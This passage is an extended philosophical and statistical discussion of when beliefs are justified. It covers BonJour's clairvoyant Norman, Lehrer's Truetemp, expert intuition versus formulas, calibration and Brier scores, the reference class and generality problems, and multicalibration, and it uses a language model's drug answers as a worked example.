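A belief can be justified in this sense and still be more likely false than true. Suppose someone starts from a true belief and reasons through seven steps, each of which is right 90% of the time, and one wrong step makes the conclusion false. The conclusion is then right only 0.9⁷ ≈ 48% of the time, but it counts as justified because every step passes Goldman's test. Goldman concedes this in a note, and replies that he is describing the ordinary idea of justification, which people formed without thinking about such chains. That is a fair defence of the theory, but anyone deciding whether to act on the conclusion also needs to know how likely it is to be true.

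### Norman and Truetemp

From 1980 onwards, the American philosopher Laurence BonJour attacked externalism with a series of imaginary clairvoyants, which Hauptli (2013) describes in *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge*. Each one comes to believe, through reliable clairvoyance, that the President is in New York. Samantha believes it despite evidence that he is somewhere else. Casper has often tried to confirm his power and failed. Maud's friends have given her much evidence that nobody has such a power. An externalist can deal with these three by adding that a justified believer must not ignore evidence to the contrary. Norman is a harder case, because his clairvoyance is completely reliable and he has no evidence for or against it when he finds himself believing that the President is in New York.

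Keith Lehrer's 1990 case of Mr Truetemp is similar but involves nothing paranormal. Nagel (2012) quotes it in full in *Knowledge and Reliability*. A surgeon has put a tiny, accurate thermometer in Truetemp's head without his knowledge, and the device gives him thoughts about the temperature. He is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but he accepts the thoughts and never checks them. He correctly thinks that it is 104 degrees. Lehrer says that Truetemp surely doesn't know this. People without philosophical training are less sure, and in some surveys most of them say that he does.

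BonJour's argument about Norman can be set out in five steps.

1. Norman's belief comes from a process that always produces true beliefs. If reliability is enough for justification, the belief is justified.
2. Norman has no reason to think that the process is reliable. As far as he can tell, his belief is no better than a stray hunch.
3. It is irrational and irresponsible to accept a belief that, as far as one can tell, is no better than a stray hunch.
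4. If accepting a belief is irrational and irresponsible, the belief is not justified.
5. So Norman's belief is not justified, and reliability is not enough.

BonJour thinks the argument applies to every kind of belief. If reliability alone can't justify a clairvoyant belief, he asks, why should it justify a belief that comes from eyesight?

BonJour also gives an example about acting. Norman believes, on ordinary evidence, that the Attorney General is in Chicago. BonJour says that if Norman had to bet on either this belief or his belief about the President, it would be rational to choose the one about the Attorney General. That is hard to deny, even though the belief about the President is in fact the safer bet. But, as with the surgeon and the kidney, an externalist could agree about the bet and still say that both beliefs are justified.

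### Replies to the argument

Robert Fogelin, whom Hauptli quotes, rejects step 3. People can tell without looking whether their legs are slightly apart. Most of them have never heard of the sense that tells them this, and many believe there are only five senses, which implies that it doesn't exist. Nobody thinks them irresponsible for trusting it. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, also objects that BonJour relies on a questionable idea of what rationality and responsibility demand. Fogelin's example shows that people needn't know how a sense works before they trust it, but not that they need no evidence that it works. They have been looking down and finding their legs where they expected them since they were babies, whereas Norman has never checked anything.

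Nagel rejects step 1, using Truetemp and Amanda, a later clairvoyant of BonJour's. In both cases a thought comes to mind and the person then accepts it. People normally stop to ask where a puzzling thought came from, such as whether they heard, saw or dreamed it. How well this check works depends on what they can consciously call to mind. Truetemp can call to mind nothing that supports his thought, but he accepts it anyway. Nagel argues that accepting thoughts in this way is unreliable, however good the thermometer is. An internalist can answer that the thermometer makes Truetemp accept only thoughts about the temperature, and those are always right. Whether his belief comes from a reliable process then depends on whether the process is "accepting puzzling thoughts" or "accepting this thermometer's thoughts", and reliabilists have no agreed way of choosing.

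Other replies try to explain away the feeling that Norman is unjustified. Wallis, in *Internalism and Irrationality*, attributes this feeling to the example's use of clairvoyance, which most adults distrust, and suggests calling it "process P" instead. Goldman later proposed that people keep mental lists of good and bad ways of forming beliefs and compare new cases with them. Clairvoyance sounds like something on the bad list, so people condemn it even after hearing that it is reliable. Neither reply works as well for Truetemp, because people don't generally distrust thermometers. Nagel adds that if Truetemp's way of forming beliefs is on neither list, people should have no reaction to it, but many react negatively.

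Jack Lyons instead concedes that reliability is not enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that to be justified, a belief not based on inference must come from a system that developed through both learning and innate constraints, as eyesight does. Readers tend to imagine that Norman acquired his power recently, perhaps from radioactive waste, in which case it doesn't qualify. But Lyons's condition leaves unclear what is wrong with a Norman who was born clairvoyant and developed the power as he grew up, but has never checked it.

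### Whether Norman has a defeater

Many reliabilists accept that Norman is unjustified and say that he has a defeater. Goldman had already added a condition of this kind in 1979 to handle a case of his own. Jones remembers being seven. His parents, whom he has every reason to trust, tell him falsely that he had amnesia at that age and that his memories of it are not genuine. He keeps trusting the memories, which are real and reliable, but he doesn't seem justified in doing so. Goldman therefore required that the believer have no other reliable process available that would have led him to drop the belief. Jones had one, because he could have taken his parents' word into account. The condition covers only thinking about evidence the believer already has, and doesn't require him to look for more.

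Goldman considered counting a belief as justified only if the believer also has a reliably formed belief that it is reliably caused. He rejected this partly because animals and young children would then have no justified beliefs.

BonJour replied that the condition about other available processes doesn't rule out Norman's belief, because Norman has no evidence against his power to consider. Beddor (2015), in *Process Reliabilism’s Troubles with Defeat*, notes that Goldman later suggested treating the belief as initially justified but defeated. The defeater would have to come from general knowledge. Any normal adult knows that people don't learn where the President is from a thought that pops into their heads, and that such thoughts are often wrong. If Norman considered this, he would presumably drop the belief. BonJour can stipulate that Norman lacks this knowledge, but then Norman is so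 unlike an ordinary adult that it is hard to form a clear opinion about him.

Beddor's own objection is to Goldman's account of defeaters. In the counterexample, Harry sees a tree. He is very good at predicting what the philosopher Peter Unger, a radical sceptic in 1975, would have advised in any situation. He also admires Unger so much that he would stop believing that there is a tree if he thought about Unger's advice now. Harry therefore has a reliable process available that would make him drop his belief, so on Goldman's account the belief is defeated. But it plainly isn't, because Harry isn't thinking about Unger and has no good reason to doubt that the tree is there. The natural repair is to require that a defeater be a good reason for doubt. Goldman can't do that without giving up part of his project, which was to explain justification without using notions such as "good reason".

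*Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) argues that the existing reliabilist replies all fail, and proposes that the defeater comes from the mind's system for monitoring its thoughts. If that system is working properly, it should signal that something is wrong when a belief appears with no apparent source. This fits the case of Truetemp, who is puzzled by his thoughts but ignores his puzzlement.

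### Being reliable and having evidence of it

Norman's visions are always true, but he has no evidence that they are. Goldman and BonJour reach different verdicts because Goldman considers how often the visions are true, while BonJour considers what Norman knows about how often they are true. What Norman knows also matters under the error-rate requirement, though the requirement covers what he may do rather than what he may believe. He has no estimate of how likely he is to be wrong, so he shouldn't bet that the President is in New York or cancel a meeting because he believes it.

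Now suppose Norman writes down each vision of where the President is and checks it in the newspaper the next day. After 50 visions he has made no mistakes. A source that was wrong 6% of the time would get 50 right in a row less than once in 20 attempts (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045), so he can be fairly confident that his error rate is below 6%. After 300 visions without a mistake, he can be equally confident that it is below 1%. He still doesn't know how he does it and has no argument about the President's movements, but he now meets the error-rate requirement and can bet accordingly. His visions were just as reliable before he started keeping records, but he didn't yet have this evidence that they were.

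Grimm (2004), in *Externalism and Conditional Reasons*, uses a case like this against BonJour. A clairvoyant called Bertha has a vision that the mayor of Hoboken has been killed in a particular way and place. She reserves judgement, flies to New Jersey, sees the body at the funeral and hears that he died just as she had seen. If she then trusts her visions, she seems to deserve credit for having checked. Grimm argues that BonJour can't give her any, because BonJour thinks sight and testimony need their own justification before they can support anything, and Bertha relied on both without justifying either. If so, BonJour's standard is too strict, since hardly anyone has justified their eyesight in the way he requires.

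Bertha's vision was so detailed that luck can hardly explain its success in Hoboken. But she can't tell from one success how often she is wrong. If she has had nine other visions that she never checked, she should check them before she trusts the next one. Goldman makes a related point about an imaginary world in which wishes usually come true. He isn't sure whether people there are justified if they simply believe what they wish. But he finds it quite unproblematic that their beliefs are justified if they have learned from experience that wishful thinking works and rely on it for that reason.

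One odd consequence is that other people may be entitled to act on Norman's belief when he isn't. BonJour says that an observer who knew about Norman's power could use him as a thermometer. If Norman's secretary has logged his remarks about the President for a year and found them accurate, she can book a flight to New York based on the latest one. Norman shouldn't book one himself, because he hasn't seen the log.

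### Chick sexers

Philosophers often use the chick sexer as a real-life example of someone like Norman. Hatcheries that produce laying hens want to separate females from males within about a day of hatching, when the two look almost identical. *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) describes experts who sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy, looking at each for less than half a second. As philosophers tell it, the experts have no idea how they do it.

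Biederman and Shiffrar's experiment casts doubt on that version. They showed 18 photographs of the relevant part of the chick, several of them difficult, to people with no experience, who got 60.5% right. Then they told these novices where to look and to check whether a certain small structure was rounded outwards or was flat or hollow. On a second attempt the novices got 84% right, about the same as professionals who saw the same pictures. Horsey (2002), in *The Art of Chicken Sexing*, also objects that sexers learn to look for particular features and can describe them. Much of what professionals know can be put into words, although the experiment doesn't show that a page of instructions is enough to make an expert, since professionals work with live birds at great speed.

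Even if the philosophers' version were true and chick sexers could not explain their judgements, a hatchery would have no reason to care. It can find out how often the sexers are wrong by checking the sex of the chicks once they have grown.

### Experts against formulas

Many professionals can give reasons for their judgements but have never checked how often they are right. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting things such as whether a prisoner will reoffend or a student will get good grades. An expert can study information about the person and form an opinion, or a clerk can put the information into a formula based on past cases. Meehl found between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on how strict the selection criteria were. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

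The formulas can be very simple. In a 1965 study, Lewis Goldberg examined how well psychologists could use a personality questionnaire to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. His best rule adds a patient's scores on three of the questionnaire's scales, subtracts the scores on two others, and classes the patient as psychotic if the result is 45 or more. It was right for 70% of 861 patients. The 29 judges, all clinical psychologists or trainees, averaged 62%, and the best of them got 67%. The rule was more accurate than any of the judges, even though it produces only a total and a psychologist could have discussed each patient at length.

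Grove, Zald, Lebow and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction*, combined the results of 136 studies on human health and behaviour. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts in 6% to 16%. Neither the type of judge nor their experience made much difference. Experts did relatively worse when the information included an interview, even though interviews provide a lot of material for reasons. Ægisdóttir, White, Spengler and colleagues (2006), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, looked only at mental health and found a similar advantage for formulas, of about 13% in the most rigorous studies.

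In many of these studies there was no real difference, and the formulas' average advantage is modest. Experts also do work that the formulas depend on, such as deciding what to measure. Meehl himself pointed out that an expert can notice something rare that the formula leaves out. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight because he goes every week, someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. But experts who may overrule a formula whenever they like tend to see too many exceptions, and usually do worse than if they had followed it.

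These studies compare ways of combining information. They show that a trained person who can say a lot about a case may be wrong more often than a formula that just adds up the information, and that this can only be discovered by counting the errors. They can't show that giving reasons makes anyone less accurate, because they don't compare people who give reasons with people who don't.

### When intuition deserves trust

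Daniel Kahneman worked in the tradition that Meehl started and was suspicious of expert intuition. Gary Klein admired it, having studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to find out where they disagreed, and agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition.

- The environment must be regular enough that the available cues really do indicate what will happen.
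- The person must have had a good opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with prompt and clear feedback.

Chess players meet both conditions, and the authors think that fire commanders and nurses often do. People who pick individual shares or make long-term political forecasts do not meet the first condition, and practice cannot help them. Some professionals meet the conditions for one part of their job but not for another. A psychotherapist finds out immediately how a patient reacts to a remark, but may never find out how the patient is doing ten years later.

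Kahneman and Klein describe a study of nurses who could often tell that a premature baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses couldn't say how they knew. Researchers went through particular cases with them in detail and identified a range of cues. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A hospital that ignored nurses who couldn't give an argument would have lost early warnings.

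Kahneman and Klein stress that people can be very confident in worthless intuitions, so confidence can't replace a track record. Meeting their two conditions can't fully replace one either, because the conditions indicate where to expect a low error rate but not how low. A nurse who meets both might be wrong about 2% or 20% of babies, and a doctor deciding whether to start antibiotics would want to know which.

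### Reasons that people make up

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) presents evidence that people often can't tell what their beliefs rest on, although the argument requirement assumes that they usually can. In one experiment, 52 people compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but from left to right, 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of people chose them, so position clearly mattered. When asked for their reasons, people mentioned things like the knit, and nobody mentioned position. When the experimenters asked whether position might have had an effect, virtually everyone said no.

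In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words. Those whose list included "ocean–moon" were about twice as likely as other students to say Tide when the experimenters later asked them to name a detergent. They explained that Tide is the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often work out a plausible cause for their judgements, much as an outsider would, instead of observing the actual cause. Their explanations can be right or wrong in the same way as an outsider's.

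Newell and Shanks (2014) question the stocking experiment in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*. They argue that people probably examined the pairs from left to right, and may have preferred each new pair to the last if it seemed no worse. In that case, position affected only the order in which people looked, and they weren't wrong to deny choosing a pair because of its position. This is a good objection, but the four pairs were identical, so none of them can have had a better knit.

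Later experiments avoid the problem. Johansson, Hall, Sikström and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. They noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by mentioning features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Those features can't have led them to choose the other face.

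Asking people for reasons can also change their judgement. In *Thinking Too Much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters for the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th. Before rating the jams, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, and the others wrote about something unrelated. The ratings of students who had not analysed their reasons matched the experts' fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The average for students who had analysed their reasons was 0.11. Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people write down whatever is easy to put into words, such as how chunky a jam is, and then adjust their liking to fit what they wrote.

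The experiment was small, and it used the magazine tasters' rankings as the standard of accuracy, though a student who prefers the jam ranked 44th isn't mistaken in the way that someone who misidentifies a mushroom is. Halberstadt and Levine (1999), in *Effects of Reasons Analysis on the Accuracy of Predicting Basketball Games*, tested predictions that could be clearly right or wrong. Fans who analysed their reasons before predicting the results of college tournament games picked fewer winners than fans who didn't.

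The evidence for a related effect is stronger. In a 1990 experiment by Schooler and Engstler-Schooler, people who described a bank robber's face after watching a video were worse at picking him out of a line-up. Alogna and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, had more than 20 laboratories repeat the experiment. With the original timing, describing the face reduced correct identifications by about 16 percentage points. When people described the face soon after the video, the reduction was about 4 points.

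People form quick impressions of jams, faces and basketball that they have trouble describing. Nobody has shown that writing out the steps makes people worse at long division. Nagel, reviewing the psychology, says that more cautious and systematic thinking improves reliability, other things being equal, but isn't necessary for it, since people recognise faces accurately without such thinking.

### What a demand for reasons can still do

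If people often invent their reasons, being able to give one is poor evidence that someone has a good ground for her belief. Someone who dismissed every belief that came without an argument would ignore the nurses and listen to the stocking shoppers. The experiments undermine the use of stated reasons as reports of how people reached their beliefs, but an invented reason may still be a good one. If a shopper says that the pair on the right has a finer knit, anyone can check the knit, whether or not it influenced her choice. Likewise, a doctor's textbook reason for a diagnosis can be checked even if she really made the diagnosis at a glance.

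Reasons are also useful for teaching and testing a judgement. Once researchers had identified the nurses' cues, other nurses could learn them without years on the ward. People could also test each cue separately, which they can't do with a feeling that a baby looks wrong.

Sometimes the flaw in a good record shows up only when someone asks how the judgement works. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century physician who was known for spotting typhoid before any symptoms appeared. He felt patients' tongues, and those he picked out regularly came down with the disease. He seemed to be detecting typhoid they already had, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, and many of them caught it from him. Counting more cases would only have made him more confident. He would have done better to ask how feeling a healthy person's tongue could reveal typhoid.

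## What error rate a single belief has

The receptionist's 2% error rate describes 200 calls. Her belief that Mr Okafor is on the line now is either true or false, and a single belief has no frequency of error. The patient has the same difficulty, because she wants to know how likely one reply about two particular medicines is to be wrong. If only groups have error rates, it is unclear how anyone could meet the error-rate requirement, which is to estimate the error rate of the belief they are about to act on.

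*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) surveys what a probability for one person could mean and distinguishes two approaches. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) illustrates them with the example of forecasting Alice's chance of dying within 12 months. A forecaster who works from group to individual picks a group that includes Alice, finds the share of its members who died within a year, and gives her that figure. A forecaster who works from individual to group starts with a figure for each person and averages these to get figures for groups. Alice will either die or not, so on both approaches people can check the figures only against what happens to groups.

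### Calibration and the Brier score

Suppose a trainee pharmacist gives each of N answers a probability of being right. For each probability p that she uses, let n(p) be the number of answers that get it, and let ρ(p) be the share of those answers that are right. Her calibration error is

K = Σ (n(p)/N) × (ρ(p) − p)²

where the sum runs over all the probabilities she uses. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, count a forecaster as well calibrated if K goes to zero as the forecasts accumulate. As an example of bad calibration they quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied political and economic pundits between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave a probability of 65% to rosy scenarios that came about 15% of the time. Pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that came about 12% of the time.

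A forecaster can have no calibration error and still be of little use, like the trainee pharmacist who was 75% confident of all 200 answers. Foster and Hart (2023) imagine two perfectly calibrated forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while the other says 50% every day.

The Brier score, named after an American meteorologist, distinguishes the two. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower scores are better. The perfect forecaster scores 0 and the other scores 0.25. The score has three parts:

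Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base uncertainty

Base uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the share of all claims that are true, so it is the same for everyone who forecasts the same claims. Resolution is Σ (n(p)/N) × (ρ(p) − b)², which is large if claims given high probabilities turn out true much more often than claims given low ones.

Among claims with the same stated probability p, of which a fraction ρ are true, the average squared difference between p and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false) is (p − ρ)² + ρ(1 − ρ). Averaged over all claims, the (p − ρ)² terms give the calibration error, and the ρ(1 − ρ) terms give base uncertainty minus resolution. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) treats base uncertainty minus resolution as a single quantity, refinement, and shows that a similar split holds for every proper scoring rule, meaning any penalty that is lowest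 on average for a forecaster who states the true probability.

Suppose a language model answers 1,000 questions about drugs and gets 900 right. It gets 780 of 800 right (97.5%) on common drugs, but only 120 of 200 (60%) on rare drugs. The table shows four ways of assigning confidence to these answers.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Resolution | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
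| 90% on every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 97.5% on common drugs, 60% on rare ones | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.0675 |
| 99% on common drugs, 80% on rare ones | 0.0082 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.0757 |
| 100% on right answers, 0% on wrong ones | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

The flat 90% is calibrated over the whole test, but it is 7.5 points too low for common drugs and 30 points too high for rare ones. The source in the third row is overconfident about both groups but still gets a better Brier score than the flat 90%, because its confidence drops when the drug is rare.

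A listener can also correct that source's figures. Foster and Hart describe a method in which the listener replaces each of a forecaster's figures with the share of claims that have so far come true when the forecaster gave that figure. Someone who has kept a record would learn to treat "80%" as 60% and "99%" as 97.5%. The method doesn't improve the flat 90%, because the record for that figure mixes both kinds of drug.

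Calibration is still worth having. Foster and Hart prove that if someone always takes the best action for the stated probability, then calibration error, measured in what she stands to gain or lose, equals her regret. Regret is how much better she would have done with the best single action for each stated probability, chosen in hindsight. If the probabilities are calibrated, she has no regret. But if all 1,000 answers have the same stated probability of 90%, this only means that she chose correctly between trusting all of them and trusting none. She might have done much better by trusting only the 800 about common drugs.

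### Becoming calibrated without knowing the subject

Where it rains every other day, a forecaster can be calibrated by saying 50% each day, and he needs to know only how often it rains. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster doesn't need to know even that. If he announces a chance of rain each evening and sees the weather the next day, he can ensure that his forecasts become calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does.

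The forecaster has to choose his forecasts partly at random. If he used a fixed rule, an opponent who knew it and controlled the weather could make it rain whenever he gave a chance of rain below 50%, and keep it dry whenever he gave 50% or more. All his forecasts would be at least 50 points off, and his calibration error would never fall below 0.25. If he randomises, the opponent can't know exactly what he will forecast.

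Foster and Vohra's later review outlines a proof.

1. Treat forecasting over a fixed number of days as a game. The forecaster may say only 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1, and he tries to keep his calibration error low while the opponent tries to make it high.
2. Suppose that the opponent has to reveal her strategy before the game, including the odds she uses if she randomises. The forecaster can then work out the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest figure he may use. Over enough days, his expected calibration error is at most about 1/k.
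3. By the minimax theorem, a standard result in game theory, it makes no difference in such a game which player has to reveal a strategy first, provided that both may randomise.
4. So the forecaster has a randomised strategy that keeps his expected error just as low against any opponent, even if she reveals nothing.

A forecasting strategy that works against an opponent trying to defeat it also works for real weather, but the guarantee takes a long time to have much effect. According to *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (2026), Foster and Vohra's original bound lets the total error over T forecasts, measured as the gap between stated and actual frequencies, grow in proportion to T^(2/3). The bound on the average error per forecast therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/3), so reducing it to a tenth takes a thousand times as many forecasts.

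In the long run, a forecaster who knows no meteorology can also pass any countable list of stricter calibration checks, such as separate checks for odd days, even days and days that follow rain. Foster and Vohra also report a more general theorem by Alvaro Sandroni. If a test gives a result after a finite number of forecasts, and a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would very probably pass it, then someone who knows the test but nothing about the subject can pass it with the same high probability.

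These results apply to forecasters who see each outcome before they make the next forecast. A model that answers 1,000 drug questions without feedback can't use Foster and Vohra's method, though anyone who knows that 90% of its answers are right can attach 90% to each one. The results also apply to forecasters judged individually. If two forecasters predict the same days, comparing their Brier scores can show that one distinguishes wet days from dry ones and the other doesn't.

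Calibration alone is therefore not enough for someone who is about to act. If the patient knows that one of her medicines is rare, she shouldn't rely on the flat 90%, even though it is calibrated. The error-rate requirement is reasonable only if the estimate also uses whatever she knows that bears on how likely the reply is to be wrong.

### Choosing a reference class

The reply that the patient received belongs to many groups of answers, such as answers about drugs, answers about rare drugs, answers with no explanation and answers to questions typed late at night. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach wrote in 1949 that an event "may be incorporated in many reference classes, from which different probabilities will result," a passage that *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes. Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem.

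Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. For the patient, this means using 60% instead of 90%. But two classes can overlap without either containing the other. Suppose her second medicine is a rare antihistamine, and the published test results show 120 right answers out of 200 on rare drugs and 95 out of 100 on antihistamines. Ten of the questions were about rare antihistamines, but the results don't list them separately. Only 5 answers on antihistamines were wrong, so at least 5 of those ten were right. The success rate on this test for her kind of question could be anything from 50% to 100%, and neither 60% nor 95% is clearly the better estimate. Reichenbach thought people should draw no conclusion in such cases until they had data on the overlap.

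Doctors face the same problem with formulas that predict a patient's risk of disease. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) reviews evidence that valid formulas can give the same person very different risks because they use different risk factors. One formula might group a man with smokers of his age and another with people who have his cholesterol level, and both estimates could be correct for their groups. Stern concludes that there is no unique way to distribute risk among individuals in a population.

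Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this problem affects versions of all the main theories of probability, not only the theory that probabilities are frequencies. These include theories on which a probability is a person's degree of belief. Some versions avoid the problem, but he thinks they do so only because they have so little content that it is unclear why probabilities should guide anyone's actions. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* replies that there isn't really a problem, because people construct probabilities by building models rather than discovering them in events. That may remove the puzzle about which figure is true, but the patient would still have to decide which model to use before she takes the pill.

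The problem is less troubling if the figure describes a belief together with what the believer knows. Before the patient finds out that her medicine is rare, 90% is a sensible estimate of the chance that the reply is right. Once she finds out, she should use 60% instead. This doesn't help her with the rare antihistamine, for which she lacks the data, but it means she needn't look for a single correct class independent of what she knows.

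### The generality problem

Reliabilists need reference classes too, since they judge a belief by how often the process behind it produces true beliefs. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, argue that they have no acceptable way to choose one. In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes that it is a maple. The events in her eyes and brain happen only once, so they have no success rate. Only a type of process has one, and these events belong to countless types:

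- forming a belief by sight
- classifying a tree by the shape of its leaves
- seeing something that looks very like a maple leaf and concluding that there is a maple nearby
- identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction (in this case, a pane of glass)

These types differ greatly in reliability. If the type is very broad, reliabilists have to treat well-founded and careless beliefs alike. If it covers only this one belief, its success rate is 100% or 0%, so every true belief counts as justified.

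Conee and Feldman call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak". They set three conditions for one. Reliabilists must choose types by a general rule instead of case by case, the results must fit reasonable judgements about which beliefs are justified, and the rule must not rely on some other theory of justification. Everyday categories don't meet these conditions, because a quick glance can justify believing that there is a tree in the garden but not a belief about how many leaves it has. Scientific categories don't meet them either, because the same event may be an electrochemical process, a perceptual process and a case of recognising a face.

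*Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* (Dutant and Olsson, 2013) examines a solution that James Beebe proposed in 2004. Beebe begins with processes that solve the same kind of problem by the same procedure in the same kind of mind. He then divides them by any factor that affects how often they produce true beliefs, such as the light or the distance. He stops when no further division would change that frequency, and uses the broadest resulting class that includes the process that produced the belief. The description of what Smith did should therefore include the good light, which makes people better at recognising trees, but not the day of the week.

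Dutant and Olsson prove that this rule makes every true belief reliable and every false one unreliable. Their argument is simple.

1. Suppose the chosen class contains some true beliefs and some false ones.
2. Divide it into the true beliefs and the false beliefs. The success rates are now 100% and 0%, so the division makes a difference.
3. By Beebe's rule, the original class was therefore too broad.
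4. So the rule can only ever choose a class whose success rate is 100% or 0%.

Ignoring small differences in success rate doesn't help. Suppose a division counts only if it changes the success rate by at least 20 points. Dividing a mixed class into true and false beliefs gives success rates of 100% and 0%. At least one of these differs from the original rate by 50 points or more, so the division still counts.

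Wesley Salmon had dealt with this difficulty in his earlier work on reference classes by allowing only divisions that people can make without referring to the outcome. If the question is how often a draw from an urn is red, "draws made with the left hand" is an acceptable class, but "draws of a red ball" is not. Dutant and Olsson reply with another version of Smith, who calls any tree with biggish leaves a maple. Near maples he is usually right, and "near maples" doesn't obviously refer to the outcome. The modified rule could therefore count his belief as reliable when he happens to be among maples, although his method is poor and his belief seems unjustified. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) adds a practical objection to such rules. Knowing that no further division would make a difference requires checking every possible division, which nobody can do with finite data.

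Dutant and Olsson's objection is a good one against a theory of justification, but it counts for much less against using such a class to decide what to do. They say that Salmon's rule gives something like the probability that Smith's belief is true in his present circumstances. Smith needs that probability if he is about to tap the tree for syrup. He can take into account that nearly all the trees around him are maples only if he knows it. If he does know it, he should take it into account, even though it does nothing to improve his method.

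Some philosophers reply that every theory of justification has a version of the generality problem, and others that the context determines the right type. Olsson (2011), in *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, argues that the dispute is partly about how far people agree on how reliable a process is, which nobody has settled. He thinks work in cognitive psychology suggests they agree more than Conee and Feldman suppose. Agreement might save reliabilism as an account of how people use the word "justified". But the patient still wouldn't have an error rate, since people can agree that asking a language model is "fairly reliable" without knowing how often it is wrong about rare antihistamines.

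### Calibration within many groups at once

*Multicalibration*, a method from computer science, avoids choosing a single class by requiring a source's stated probabilities to be calibrated within every group on a list. The groups may overlap. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method to prevent a kind of unfairness. A bank could give everyone in a poor district the district's low average probability of repaying a loan. Its probabilities would be calibrated for the district, but residents who were very likely to repay would not get loans. If those residents form a group on the list, the bank's probabilities have to be calibrated for them too.

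The method starts with any set of stated probabilities and looks for a group in which one of them is too far from the share of answers that are right. It corrects that probability for that group, then searches again. In the drug example, it might start with 90% for every answer and find that only 60% of the answers on rare drugs are right. Changing the probability for rare drugs to 60% lowers the Brier score by 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.018. Changing the probability for common drugs to 97.5% lowers it by another 0.8 × 0.075² = 0.0045. If the list also includes questions about children, the method may need to change some probabilities again for those questions. Each correction lowers the score by at least a fixed amount, and the score can't fall below zero, so the process must end.

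Calibrating a predictor on a short list of groups can leave large errors within those groups. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, examined a system that predicts whether a language model's answers are correct, after calibrating it for each topic. For computer security questions with a predicted confidence of 70% to 80%, average confidence was 76.1% and 74.7% of answers were right. But when the model's written reasoning covered several plausible answers, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest, although average confidence was about 76% in both groups. Adding groups based on the written reasoning to the list reduced the Brier score by between 4.5% and 15.0% on four sets of questions, compared with using topics alone.

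The list cannot include every possible group, because "answers that are wrong" is a group, and calibration within every group would therefore require perfect predictions. Beebe's rule fails for the same reason. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues include only fairly large groups that a program of limited complexity could pick out from information available beforehand. The restriction is their answer to anyone who searches the results afterwards and finds a group that did better than predicted. If nobody could have identified the group in advance, its members may just have been lucky.

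In a simple version of the method, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups on the list, because one example can count towards many groups. But halving the permitted error in this version can multiply the number of examples by 2⁶ = 64, and so can halving the size of the smallest group. Another version needs fewer examples. A person may also belong to a combination of groups that isn't on the list. For example, figures that are calibrated for rare drugs and for antihistamines may still be wrong for rare antihistamines.

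### What data alone cannot guarantee

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) shows that, without a list of groups, a method can guarantee little about its accuracy for each individual case if it assumes only that old and new cases come from the same source. In the paper's example, a doctor tells a patient to expect her blood pressure to fall by 10 to 15 points on a new drug. Known methods can ensure that such statements are true for 95% of patients overall, but they allow the doctor to be wrong about every patient under 25, provided that she is right about more than 95% of older ones.

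Patients would prefer a 95% guarantee that held for each of them, given their age, history and symptoms. Earlier work proved this impossible unless the predicted range is, on average, infinitely wide. If no two patients are exactly alike, the doctor's records contain nobody exactly like the new patient. Without further assumptions, the doctor can't rule out that the new patient will respond quite differently from similar patients.

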